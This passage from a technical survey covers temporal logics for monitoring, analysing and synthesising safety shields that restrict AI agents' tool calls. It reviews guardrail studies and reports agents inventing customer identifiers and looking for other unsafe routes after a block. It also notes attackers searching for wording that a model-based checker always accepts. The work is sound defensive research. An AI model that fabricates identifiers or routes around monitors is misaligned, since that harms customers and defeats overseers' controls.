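| STL | As for MTL | As for MTL | As for MTL | Replacement of comparisons by propositions |
| LTL with constant comparisons | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete for finite-state systems | Decidable | Narizzano and colleagues; Felli and colleagues |
| LTL with cross-step arithmetic | Undecidable | Undecidable for systems with unbounded numbers | Undecidable | Felli and colleagues; Geatti and colleagues |
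| LTL with stored data values | Decidable for one value, future operators and finite traces; otherwise undecidable | Decidable for finite-state systems | Same as satisfiability | Demri and Lazić |
| First-order LTL | Undecidable | In EXPSPACE for finite-state systems | Undecidable | Bauer and colleagues; Konur |
| Monodic fragment with two variables | EXPSPACE-complete on finite traces | As for first-order LTL | Does not follow from satisfiability, because describing the past trace takes equality | Artale and colleagues |

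The four refund rules fall into different rows:

| Rule | Row | Analysis before deployment | Work for a monitor at each refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no refund before approval | LTLf | Decidable, and easy at this size | Read one bit |
| B: no refund above $50 | Constant comparisons | Decidable, and no harder than propositional logic | One comparison |
| C: at most $200 per session | Cross-step arithmetic | Undecidable for the row, but the search ends for this rule | One addition and one comparison |
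| D: refunds only to accounts that have paid | Monodic fragment | Decidable, with an exponential-space worst case | One look-up |

The monitor does nearly the same work for every rule, but the analysis ranges from propositional logic to a problem that is undecidable in general. Results for separate rows don't automatically combine. For example, a limit of $500 per customer in any 30 days needs a running total for every customer, which combines arithmetic across steps with a function on an open-ended set of objects. Neither the finite-memory argument for rule C nor the monodic fragment for rule D covers this case.

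### Policies that nobody can analyse

When a company can monitor a policy but not analyse it, it discovers conflicts between rules only when the monitor starts blocking legitimate work. Rules A to D are all bans, so a session in which nothing happens satisfies them, and it would also satisfy almost any set of contradictory bans on refunds. A useful consistency check therefore needs to test whether some session satisfies all the rules *and* contains a refund.

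The partial search for finite traces can show that a permitted refund is possible, because it will eventually find an example if one exists. If the rules make every refund impossible, the search may never stop. Checking implication has the same limit. Suppose the shop rewrites its policy and wants to be sure that the new version permits nothing the old one forbade. The search will eventually find a session that only the new version permits, if there is one, but it may never confirm that there is none. Replaying old sessions under both versions is an easy substitute, but it reveals only the differences that those sessions trigger.

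A formula is also harder to analyze when outside code computes its atoms, as with Sapien's unrestricted Python tests. In *LeanLTL*'s example, a proposition stands for a condition on the distance to another car. Plain LTL does not connect the proposition to the distance, so it cannot be used to deduce, for example, that a car more than 10 m away is also more than 5 m away.

Treating the atoms as unrelated propositions adds impossible traces but removes no real ones, so the errors go in one direction. If the simplified rules conflict, the real rules conflict too, and any implication between the simplified rules also holds for the real ones. But a check may find the rules consistent only because of a trace that can't occur. A check of ContrAgent's contracts could therefore accept a limit of two transfers alongside a requirement for three.

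When verification is undecidable, no algorithm can check every policy, but it may still be possible to prove a property of a particular one. *LeanLTL* supports such proofs by putting temporal logic inside the proof assistant Lean, where a person writes the proof and the computer checks each step. The proof can use any mathematics that Lean supports, but someone may have to repair it whenever the policy changes.

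## What does a richer logic cost when a controller or shield is synthesised?

Synthesis is at least as hard as satisfiability, which is the special case where the environment controls nothing. Every undecidability result for satisfiability in the previous section therefore applies to synthesis. When the environment has choices, synthesis usually takes much more computation than satisfiability, even for plain LTL.

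### A game between system and environment

Synthesis tools treat a formula as a game. At each step the environment sets the variables it controls, and then the system sets its own. For the refund agent, the environment is the customers and the supervisor, who make requests and grant approvals, while the system decides on refunds. The system wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A formula is realisable if the system has a winning strategy, and a synthesised controller is a program that carries out that strategy.

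For a safety property, a tool can solve the game by working backwards:

1. Mark every state in which the trace has already violated the formula.
2. Mark every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system only replies leading to marked states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states are called the winning region. If the game starts there, the system can stay there forever, and a shield can allow any action that does not leave it.

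In the earlier example, the agent has paid out $180 and promises another $30. If promised refunds are due at the next step, step 2 marks the state after the promise. A shield would therefore block the promise, and no engineer would have to work out a stricter rule by hand.

### Full LTL and the GR(1) fragment

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. A synthesis tool has to track which parts of the formula must still come true, and a formula with n temporal parts can have 2ⁿ combinations of these. Model checking can guess one combination and test the guess later, but a controller has to act before later inputs arrive. The tool therefore tracks the set of all combinations that the history allows, and there can be 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. For n = 5, there are up to 32 combinations and about 4 billion sets. De Giacomo and Vardi showed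 that LTLf synthesis has the same worst case.

Safety properties of the form G α, where α refers only to the present and the past, avoid the second exponential. Whether α holds now depends only on the current event and on which parts of α held one step earlier, so tracking its n parts takes at most 2ⁿ states. Rule A (no refund before approval) has this form.

Worst cases are also a poor guide to typical running times. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) presents Cosy, a tool that solves a formula piece by piece, and reports that it outperformed four leading tools on 3,380 benchmark formulas. However, 3,200 of these were random, so the comparison is weak evidence about real requirements.

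GR(1), the fragment that the robot tool Spectra accepts, avoids the translation that makes full LTL expensive. Besides conditions on the starting state and on single steps, a GR(1) formula has the form:

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

If the environment makes each assumption true again and again, the system must do the same for each goal. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed in 2006 how to solve such games in time polynomial in the number of states. A state is a combination of values of the variables, so thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states, but tools can process large sets of them at once.

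Many robot missions fit this form without much effort. The robot starts at its dock, can move only between adjacent rooms, and must keep returning to each checkpoint as long as the doors keep reopening. Requirements that need memory often fit after the engineer adds a variable. For rule A, let *approved* start as false:

G(approved′ ↔ (approved ∨ approve)) ∧ G(refund → (approved ∨ approve))

Both conditions concern only one step and the next, so GR(1) allows them.

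The permitted form excludes goals such as "from some point on, the robot stays at its dock", written F G dock. An engineer can replace this goal with a stricter one, that the robot reaches the dock and never leaves, written G(dock → dock′) ∧ G F dock. The stricter goal rules out some acceptable behaviour, such as a short stop at the dock halfway through the mission. Many robot teams would accept this minor restriction to have a tool that finishes.

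### The same formula over integers and reals

Numbers introduce a different difficulty, which Rodríguez and Sánchez illustrate with a small example. The environment picks x, and the system then picks y:

G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x))

If x is below 2, the next y must exceed 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be below x.

Over the integers, the environment wins in two steps:

| Step | x | What y must satisfy | Integers | Reals |
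|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing | Any y | y = 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | y > 1 and y < 2 | No such y | y = 1.5 |

Over the reals, the system wins by choosing y = 1.5 at every step. The integer version also becomes realisable if the last comparison changes from y < x to y ≤ x, because the system can then always choose y = 2.

A tool that treats the comparisons as unrelated propositions cannot detect any of this. Write p for x < 2, q for y > 1 and r for y < x. The formula becomes:

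G((p → X q) ∧ (¬p → r))

If the system controls q and r, it can make both true at every step, so the tool reports that the formula is realisable whichever numbers x and y range over.

### Boolean abstraction step by step

Rodríguez and Sánchez correct this with a method called Boolean abstraction, which adds the missing arithmetic to the propositional formula.

The first step is to list the combinations of atoms. The example has three atoms, so there are eight combinations. For a given x, the system can bring about some of these by choosing y. This set is called a menu here (the researchers' term is "reaction").

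The second step is to find every menu that can occur. For each candidate menu, the tool asks a solver whether there is an x for which some y achieves each combination on the menu and no y achieves any other. The answers divide all possible inputs into a few classes:

| Numbers | Input | q and r | Only q | Only r | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers | x < 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Integers | x = 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
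| Integers | x > 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reals | x ≤ 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reals | 1 < x < 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reals | x ≥ 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The difficulty arises only in the row for x = 2, where the system can make q or r true but not both, because no integer y lies strictly between 1 and 2.

The third step adds the menus to the formula. Each input class gets a proposition that the environment controls, and the environment must make exactly one of them true at each step. With *low*, *equal* and *high* for the three integer classes, the extra constraint is:

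G((low → (p ∧ ¬(q ∧ r))) ∧ (equal → (¬p ∧ (q ↔ ¬r))) ∧ (high → (¬p ∧ (q ∨ r))))

In the fourth step, an ordinary LTL synthesiser solves the enlarged formula. For the integers, it finds that the environment wins by choosing *low* and then *equal*. Choosing *low* forces q at the next step, and choosing *equal* at that step forces r as well, but the menu for *equal* does not allow both. For the reals, the synthesiser returns a controller that chooses combinations.

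The last step turns these combinations into numbers while the controller runs. When x = 2 arrives, the program looks up its class, the controller chooses "q and r", and a solver finds a y between 1 and 2.

Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that the original formula is realisable exactly when the translated one is. The extra constraint concerns single steps, so safety formulas remain safety formulas and GR(1) formulas remain in GR(1).

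### What the abstraction costs

The second step takes most of the computation. Three atoms give eight combinations and 2⁸ = 256 candidate menus. Six atoms give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ menus, too many for the tool to check one at a time.

Two shortcuts reduce the number of menus the tool has to consider. If the solver finds that part of a menu is impossible, the tool can discard every menu containing that part. It can also ignore any menu that gives the system all of another menu's choices plus more, because extra choices for the system never help the environment. In the integer example, x = 2 is always at least as good for the environment as x > 2, so the tool can leave out *high* without changing the verdict.

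The researchers tested the method on six specifications based on industrial systems, such as a lift and a train, and on a series of artificial ones. These are the times for the artificial series:

| Atoms | Checking every menu | With the shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 4 | 47 min | 17 s |
| 5 | Did not finish | 69 s |
| 6 | Did not finish | 6.7 min |
| 7 | Did not finish | About 1 hour |

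Atoms that share no variables can be abstracted separately. The train specification has 36 atoms, but its largest connected group has only 12, and abstracting that group took 1.8 hours. After the abstraction, the LTL synthesiser took less than seven seconds for each specification.

The abstraction took about as long over the integers as over the reals (679 and 723 seconds with six atoms). The running time therefore depends mainly on how many atoms share variables, and an engineer can often reduce it by removing a redundant threshold.

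### Which theories work, and why cross-step comparisons don't

The method always finishes if an algorithm can decide every question of the form "is there an x such that, for all y, …?" in the theory. Such algorithms exist for linear arithmetic over the integers and for real arithmetic with multiplication. The safe-distance rule for cars, which uses squared speeds, therefore meets the condition when its variables are real numbers. No such algorithm exists for integer arithmetic with multiplication.

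The atoms must also compare values from the same step. The example formula meets this requirement even though it contains "next", because X(y > 1) compares the next y only with a constant.

The method relies on any two values of y being interchangeable if they satisfy the same atoms. Comparisons across steps break this property. Suppose a payment may never exceed the customer's current limit x or fall below the previous payment. If the limit is 10 and there is no earlier payment, then payments of 5 and 6 satisfy the same atoms. But if the next limit is 5, the system can comply after paying 5 but not after paying 6. The abstraction would have to store the exact payment, which may have infinitely many possible values. Once formulas can also add across steps, the two-counter machine from the previous section makes the general problem undecidable.

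Bookkeeping outside the formula can sometimes avoid this. For rule C (at most $200 per session), code can keep the total and supply it as an input:

G(refund → total + amount ≤ 200)

The synthesis tool then assumes that the environment can choose any total. This gives the environment more power than it really has, so the engineer can trust a verdict of "realisable". Here the system can always meet the specification by refusing a refund.

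A verdict of "unrealisable" may be wrong. Suppose the shop also promises to answer the first request in each session with an immediate refund of at least $1. An agent that has paid nothing so far can do this, but in the game the environment can set the total to $200 before the first request. To rule this out, the engineer has to add the assumption that the total is 0 until the first refund. A monitor never needs such assumptions, because it reads the real total.

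### Shields that handle numbers

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields from Boolean abstractions. In their running example, x and y are integers. If x is below 10, the next y must exceed 9, and if x is at least 10, y may be at most x. Here is a shield at work:

| Step | x | Agent's y | Requirement | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
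| 0 | 15 | 6 | y ≤ 15 | 6 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | y ≤ 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | None | 13 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | y > 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | y > 9 and y ≤ 10 | 10 |

The researchers describe two designs. One computes the winning region and allows any value that stays inside it, as in the table. The other contains a single controller that picks one combination of atoms at each step, and the shield replaces every value that produces a different combination. The second design is faster to compute but interferes more. For example, if its controller always picks "y > 9 and y ≤ x" when x = 15, the shield replaces the agent's harmless 6 at step 0.

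Ignoring generous menus never changes whether a shield exists, but it can make the shield interfere needlessly. When x = 9, every integer y satisfies exactly one of the atoms y > 9 and y ≤ x. When x = 0, y = 2 satisfies neither. A tool that leaves out the menu for x = 0 treats 0 like 9 and replaces the 2, even though 2 may be legal.

The experiments cover 13 specifications from a 2019 paper by Wu and others, whose shields handle only linear real arithmetic. The new shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to compute an output value, compared with 0.557 for the older ones. Returning the safe value closest to the agent's proposal raised the new shields' average to 0.171 milliseconds. This is fast enough for a controller that acts a hundred times a second. The paper's text and table differ by a factof ten on the time for the Boolean step, but both put it at a few microseconds at most. The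 experiments measured only speed, not how often the shields replaced safe actions.

Synthesis would add little to a monitor for rules A to D, which are all bans. Synthesis matters when doing nothing can also be a violation. For example, a car that is too close to the vehicle ahead has to brake, and the shield must detect this early enough for braking to work.

### Computing values in advance

Calling a solver at every step is a poor fit for small embedded computers because the solver may run out of time or return different values for the same input. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024), in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, replace these calls with functions computed in advance. For the requirement y > x over the integers, the function could be y = x + 1. An engineer can also ask for a function that returns, say, the smallest safe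 value.

The table shows the results for five of the six industrial specifications, averaged over 10,000 steps:

| Specification | Atoms | Preparation | Solver call per output | Precomputed function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 2 | 0.09 s | 104 µs | 1.9 µs |
| Cooker | 5 | 2.6 s | 168 µs | 2.8 µs |
| USB | 8 | 5.8 min | 304 µs | 4.8 µs |
| Stage | 14 | 3 min | 291 µs | 5.2 µs |
| Train | 36 | 2.6 hours | 262 µs | 5.0 µs |

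The functions are 50 to 60 times faster than the solver and always return the same value for the same input. But this speedup excludes the time to find the input's class. In a separate test on a small example, that step took 28 milliseconds with either method, while the functions saved only about 0.17 milliseconds, so the whole controller became less than 1% faster. The researchers expect the slow step to be easy to improve, but until then the main benefit of the functions is predictability.

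### Explaining why no shield exists

If a specification is unrealisable, the engineer needs to know why. The environment's full winning strategy is often too large to read, so Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues search for a short one (*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, 2025). They write out k steps of the specification and use a solver to find values of x that force a violation whatever the system does. The integer example needs two steps, with x = 1 and then x = 2.

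Sometimes no fixed sequence of moves lets the environment win quickly, but it can win by reacting to the system. In another of their examples, the environment plays 7. If the system answers with a negative y, its next y must exceed 9, so the environment plays 10, which requires y < 10. Otherwise the system's next y must be at most 9, so the environment plays 18, which requires y > 18. In both cases the system cannot meet both requirements.

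Searching for reactive explanations takes far longer than searching for fixed sequences. On versions of eight industrial specifications, the solver took 8 to 14 seconds to search for a fixed sequence over 100 steps, but between 6 minutes and an hour and a half to search for a reactive strategy over only 10. These figures also omit most of the time spent on abstraction. For the train, the paper lists 5.13 seconds of preprocessing, which is the time the 2023 paper gives for LTL synthesis alone.

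An explanation can show that the problem lies in the environment model. In one example, a drone must avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. One explanation shows a steady wind too strong for any controller, and another shows a wind that reverses direction from one step to the next, which is unrealistic. The engineer can add an assumption that excludes the reversing wind, which may make the shield realisable without changing the safety requirement.

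### Tools for values that carry over from step to step

Several tools allow arithmetic across time steps but are not guaranteed to finish. *Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories Using Abstraction Refinement* (2021) starts from a propositional version of the specification. If the environment's apparent winning strategy depends on something arithmetically impossible, such as a budget that stays the same after a refund, the tool adds a constraint that excludes it and tries again. The general problem is undecidable, but this procedure solves many individual cases.

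Other tools solve the game over numbers directly by working backwards, as in the safety game, but this can run forever. Suppose the system must bring a backlog of x tasks down to 0 and can finish one task per step. After one round of the computation, the computed winning states are those with x ≤ 1, after two rounds those with x ≤ 2, and so on without end.

A technique called acceleration breaks this loop by proving that the system wins from every x. Each step reduces x by 1, and a whole number cannot keep falling without reaching 0. The tool has to find a quantity that falls in this way and prove that the system can keep reducing it.

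*Issy* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2025) combines acceleration with a language that accepts both temporal formulas and games. The language can compare values across steps, as in x′ > x, which some earlier languages could not do. The main example is a system that must balance load between two components and eventually bring both loads to zero, if new load stops arriving at some point. Acceleration is needed because the starting load can be any size.

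They ran four configurations of Issy, with 20 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each benchmark. The table shows how many benchmarks three of them solved:

| Benchmarks | Total | Older acceleration | New acceleration | New acceleration, simplified formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 95 | 62 | 89 | Not applicable |
| Temporal formulas | 102 | 36 | 62 | 73 |
| Issy's own format | 56 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
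| Hard cases from an earlier paper | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Issy mostly outperformed the existing prototypes, but its results measure only whether it could decide if a controller exists. This gives Issy an advantage in the comparison with one rival, sweap, which built complete controllers. When asked for programs, Issy produced C code for 106 of the 130 benchmarks that the new acceleration had found realisable.

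*Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2026) adds another acceleration method to Issy and assembles 276 benchmarks, many of them translated between the tools' formats. It compares Issy with tools including sweap, the fixpoint solver MuVal, and Syntheos, which handles LTL modulo theories. Some of sweap's benchmarks were not well defined, and the paper uses an interpretation that seems to differ from sweap's, so Issy and sweap may have solved different problems under the same name. Most of the 276 benchmarks come from papers about synthesis tools, so a high score does not show that a tool can handle a company's safety policy.

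### Deadlines and signals

Bouyer, Bozzelli and Chevalier proved in 2006 that synthesis for MTL is undecidable even over finite sequences of timed events, where model checking is decidable. Synthesis becomes decidable if the engineer limits in advance the number of clocks the controller may use and the constants it may compare them with.

The usual alternative is to divide time into steps. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues note that an industrial specification with one deadline of 0.2 seconds and another of 20 seconds needs a horizon of 100 steps. A monitor for the 20-second rule only has to store the age of the oldest unanswered request, which has about 100 possible values. A monitor for ten such rules stores only ten numbers, but a synthesis tool may have to consider every combination of their values, about 10²⁰ states.

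For STL, engineers often plan over a short horizon instead of solving the whole game. An optimiser chooses the control inputs for the next few seconds so that the predicted signal satisfies the formula with the highest possible robustness, and it repeats the calculation when new measurements arrive. This works well with real-valued signals. But the plan usually relies on a forecast of the environment, so unlike synthesis, it doesn't guarantee that the formula will hold however the environment behaves.

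## Is logical expressiveness what holds safety enforcement back?

A richer logic is worth its extra cost only if weaker logics are the reason that enforcement fails. Researchers disagree about the main difficulty, and their explanations fall roughly into four groups:

- The languages are too weak to state the requirements.
- The languages suffice, but people and models state the requirements wrongly.
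- The formula is right, but software cannot reliably tell whether its atoms are true.
- Blocking single actions does not lead to tasks that are both safe and complete, in any language.

In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues emphasise that requirements can be stated wrongly and that blocking unsafe actions has limits. They report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct on one benchmark. In another study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings.

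Both findings, like five more of the review's nine main claims, have its lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The ratings are generous, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "High", while the guidelines for their rating system start observational studies at "Low". One person did the original screening. Three of the review's authors repeated the search in September 2026 and agreed on ten apparently eligible papers that the first search had missed.

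### Are the languages too weak?

The best evidence that limited expressiveness holds enforcement back comes from monitors that miss violations because their rules cannot link two events. On sessions with agent skills, for example, VIGIL detected twice as many violations as AgentSpec, which checks one call at a time. Chernov's rule language could express only 8 of 35 Cedar statements. But these limits belong to the rule languages of particular tools, and logics that can express the rules already exist. A developer can often remove such a limit by adding variables or a stored value.

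People also blame a logic for limits it doesn't have. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students to translate English sentences into LTL. In seven answers, students said the sentence could not be expressed in LTL, and all seven were wrong.

### Translating requirements into formulas

The review's translation figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a model translates a description of a planning problem into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In one problem, a robot with two grippers has to bring all the balls into one room. The PDDL version lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end.

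Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the description. If a translation leaves out one of the balls in the description, a planner can still solve the problem, so checking for solvability does not catch the mistake. The 34.2% figure is for a different model, Gemma 2 27B, after fine-tuning, so 24.8% and 34.2% are results for two models from 2024, not a range for language models in general.

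Many of the errors were also fairly superficial. The models kept adding object types, which the benchmark leaves out of two of its three toy domains, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. The benchmark uses a simple part of PDDL without numbers or deadlines, so the language's limited expressiveness did not cause the failed translations. But the benchmark contains no safety rules, so it doesn't measure how often a model would mistranslate a rule like "no refund above $50".

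Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) come closer to addressing that question in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents into temporal logic and checked 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, each model found a correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but someone still has to identify the correct one.

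One requirement allows manual override except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of the attempts at it were correct. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula of this form, where *auto* means that an automatic mode is active:

G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_permitted)

This requires the system to permit override under normal conditions, but it never forbids override during EMCON or HERO. When *emcon* is true, the left side is false, so the formula allows anything. The prohibition should be:

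G((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override_permitted)

Both formulas are plain LTL, so a richer logic would not have prevented the mistake.

It might have helped with another requirement, which says that only the user who started a call may talk and that the others may only listen. The models got this right in 27% of attempts, and many of their formulas covered only the speaker or only the listeners. With a quantifier, the restriction on talking is short:

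G ∀u (talks(u) → started_call(u))

The most common errors across all 450 formulas were omitting part of the requirement (32 cases) and formulating propositions badly (29 cases). Only 18 cases involved missing temporal operators. The models often combined several conditions into one proposition, or defined separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", which allows a solver to make both true at once.

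These results do not show which logic is easiest for a model to write. Newcomb and Ochoa cite an accuracy of 46.4% for translation into CTL, the logic of possible futures, but that test used different requirements and a much smaller fine-tuned model. Dantas and colleagues also list systems that translate into STL, but give no comparable accuracy figures for them. A fair test would have the same model translate the same requirements into LTL, STL and a first-order logic.

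### How people misread temporal logic

Somebody has to check the translation, and people make many mistakes with even the simplest temporal logic. Two groups of students surveyed by Greenman and colleagues got 47% of their answers wrong when translating English into LTL. A group of 29 researchers who had used LTL before got 28% wrong. Reading LTL was easier, with the two student groups getting 23% and 24% of their answers wrong and the researchers 15%.

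The most common writing error was leaving out "always". For rule A (no refund before approval), this would give "refund → O approve", which applies only to the first step of the session. Half of one student group and nine of the eleven students in the other also misread "until", thinking that φ U ψ can hold even if ψ never happens. Someone who thinks this would leave out the second half of rule A's formula, which covers sessions without a refund.

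In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether STL specifications for a game of capture the flag were valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied the specification would win. The participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. They tended to accept invalid specifications, and were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

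The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. This suggests the symbols were not the main obstacle. Participants had to work out what a set of constraints still allows, which is equally hard in English.

Predicting the outcome of a game is a different task from paraphrasing a formula, so the 45% does not show that STL is harder to read than LTL. In the STL study, longer and more deeply nested specifications did not lead to significantly more errors. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) includes a user study that compares two notations on the same tasks. Twenty people answered questions about a robot arm that sorts blocks. They got 65.0% right with standard LTLf and 86.3% with a hierarchical version, which splits a long formula into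 short ones on several levels. The researchers excluded respondents who did badly, so both figures are probably too high for people in general. Still, the gap suggests that additional structure can make a notation easier to use.

A quantifier can have either effect. It lets an engineer write rule D (refunds only to accounts that have paid) once instead of 1,000 times, which leaves fewer places for a typing error. But it also introduces a new way to get the rule wrong:

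G((∃a refund_to(a)) → O ∃a paid(a))

This formula requires some account to have paid before any account gets a refund. If account 17 has paid, the formula allows a refund to account 23.

### Does blocking actions make tasks safe?

A ban can never make an agent finish its work, no matter what logic the ban is written in. The question is how much useful work the agent can still do when a guard blocks its unsafe calls.

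*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded version, one copy of the model plans, another proposes a tool call, and a third, the verifier, accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the agent can revise the call. A task counts as a safe success if it ends in the right state with no policy violations along the way.

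| Model and domain | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy | All successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Safe success in this study was already close to zero without a verifier, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with one. Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as showing that enforcement reduces safe success, but the table shows no reduction. Enforcement did require more computation, as the guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

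The 94% also covers only one model in one domain: it is the share of non-compliant proposals that the verifier caught for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. In 93.7% of that model's retail sessions, the agent used an identifier that it had invented or had no basis for, so at most 6.3% of the sessions could succeed safely. In one session without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345 instead. A verifier following its instructions would have approved this, because they require it to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The 94% is therefore unlikely to include such look-ups.

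Dantas and colleagues explain the low safe success by agents that look for another unsafe route after a block. But the John Doe session had no verifier to block anything. A missing rule explains the result better:

G ∀v (uses_identifier(v) → O received(v))

The rule that an agent may use only identifiers it received earlier in the session has the same form as rule D, and a monitor can check it by storing the set of identifiers received. Sah and colleagues propose a check of this kind but did not test it. Of the seven systems compared in the review, six do not check whether credentials are genuine, and the seventh, Agent-C, does so only in part.

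The experiment also can't show that blocking fails "in any language", because the verifier was a prompted language model with no formal rules or lasting record of the session. It doesn't show that agents can't recover from a block either. The near-zero recovery rate that the researchers report for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is based on three safety rejections. Across both guarded designs, agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the verifier rejected a call but no tool error occurred, compared with 21.3% of the tasks with neither a rejection nor a tool error.

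Agent-C, which checks formal rules, had a different result on τ-bench. Dantas and colleagues report that it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C uses a stronger model and helps that model write a compliant call, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logic. But the result shows that enforcement need not reduce useful work.

Anand and colleagues build such help into the logic. They also write the goal as a formula, such as "a booking must eventually succeed", and turn the whole manual into a game between the agent and its environment. The solution marks each available call as unsafe, as progress towards an unmet duty, or as neither. If an agent tries to book a trip too early, MENTOR blocks the call and tells the agent to check the distance first. MENTOR also stops the agent from ending the session while a booking is still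 due. This guidance needs "eventually" and a synthesis tool, but plain LTLf is enough for the order of the calls.

The guidance is reliable only if the formulas behind it are accurate. In MENTOR, one model translates the manual into formulas and another writes example sessions. A program then uses those sessions to look for disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the examples does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

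### Atoms that a model judges

Some requirements depend on meaning, such as "send Alice a faithful summary of the notes". The temporal part is easy:

G(send → faithful)

A monitor can enforce this rule if a language model labels each summary as *faithful* or not. But a proof about the formula then guarantees only that the model labeled the summary faithful, not that it is. In Sapien's results, most of the attacks that its policies could not rule out depended on questions like whether a summary is faithful.

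How much a wrong judgement matters depends on how the formula uses the atom. In the rule above, a mistake affects one message. Compare a rule that requires the customer's consent before a refund, where a model judges whether the customer has consented:

G(refund → O consent)

If the model wrongly detects consent once, "once" remembers the mistake, and the monitor allows every later refund in the session. Naming the refund limits the damage:

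G ∀r (refund(r) → O consent(r))

Now one mistake permits one refund. The richer logic makes the system safer here, although the model's judgements are no more accurate.

Retries make mistakes more likely. If the model wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful summaries and its errors are independent, an agent that submits five unfaithful drafts has a 41% chance of having at least one accepted. A stored counter that ends the task after two rejections would reduce this risk. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker can search for wording that the model always accepts.

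A model with a low error rate can still block mostly legitimate work. If 10 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, and the model catches 9 of them but also rejects 5% of the faithful ones, then about 50 of the roughly 59 summaries it blocks are faithful. A probabilistic logic can express an acceptable error rate, but somebody has to measure the actual rate on the kinds of text the agent will encounter.

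Engineers can also move part of the judgement into ordinary code, though the model still has to judge the rest. For example, code can check that every number in the summary appears in the notes. This catches an invented figure, but it misses a summary that turns "sales did not rise by 5%" into "sales rose by 5%", and it rejects a correct total of two figures from the notes.

"Do no harm" is harder to judge than "faithful". Careful readers can check whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with the notes, since both are in the trace, and they will often agree. Whether an action causes harm may depend on events after the session ends, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Someone has to choose a definition before any logic can help, as with "reasonable care" in traffic law.

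Code can usually evaluate atoms exactly when tool calls have clear names and arguments, so atoms are not always the weak point. On SOPBench, ContrAgent caught almost the same number of violations when its most influential atom was replaced with a perfect one.

### Choosing a language

Because mistakes in the requirement are so common, it makes sense to settle its meaning before choosing a logic:

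1. Write short example traces that the rule should allow or forbid, including borderline cases and a session in which nothing happens.
2. List the atoms and decide what computes each one. If a model has to judge an atom, measure its errors and decide what happens when it is unsure.
3. Work out what a monitor has to remember, such as a bit, a total or a growing set.
4. Decide whether to monitor the rule, analyse it before deployment or synthesise a controller from it. For monitoring, keep the stored values in code and use the simplest temporal formula that works. For analysis, the formula must also describe how those values change. For synthesis, specify who controls each value.
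5. If the resulting logic is undecidable, look for a limit or a fixed list that makes the problem finite, or accept a search that may not end.
6. Run the formula on the example traces, and check that at least one useful session satisfies all the rules together.

The examples can change which logic a rule needs. Suppose a supervisor approves one refund and the agent then issues two. The formula for rule A, G(refund → O approve), allows both. If the shop wants a separate approval for each refund, the rule needs a variable:

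G ∀r (refund(r) → O approve(r))

The table assumes that one approval covers the whole session:

| Rule | Monitoring | Analysis before deployment | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
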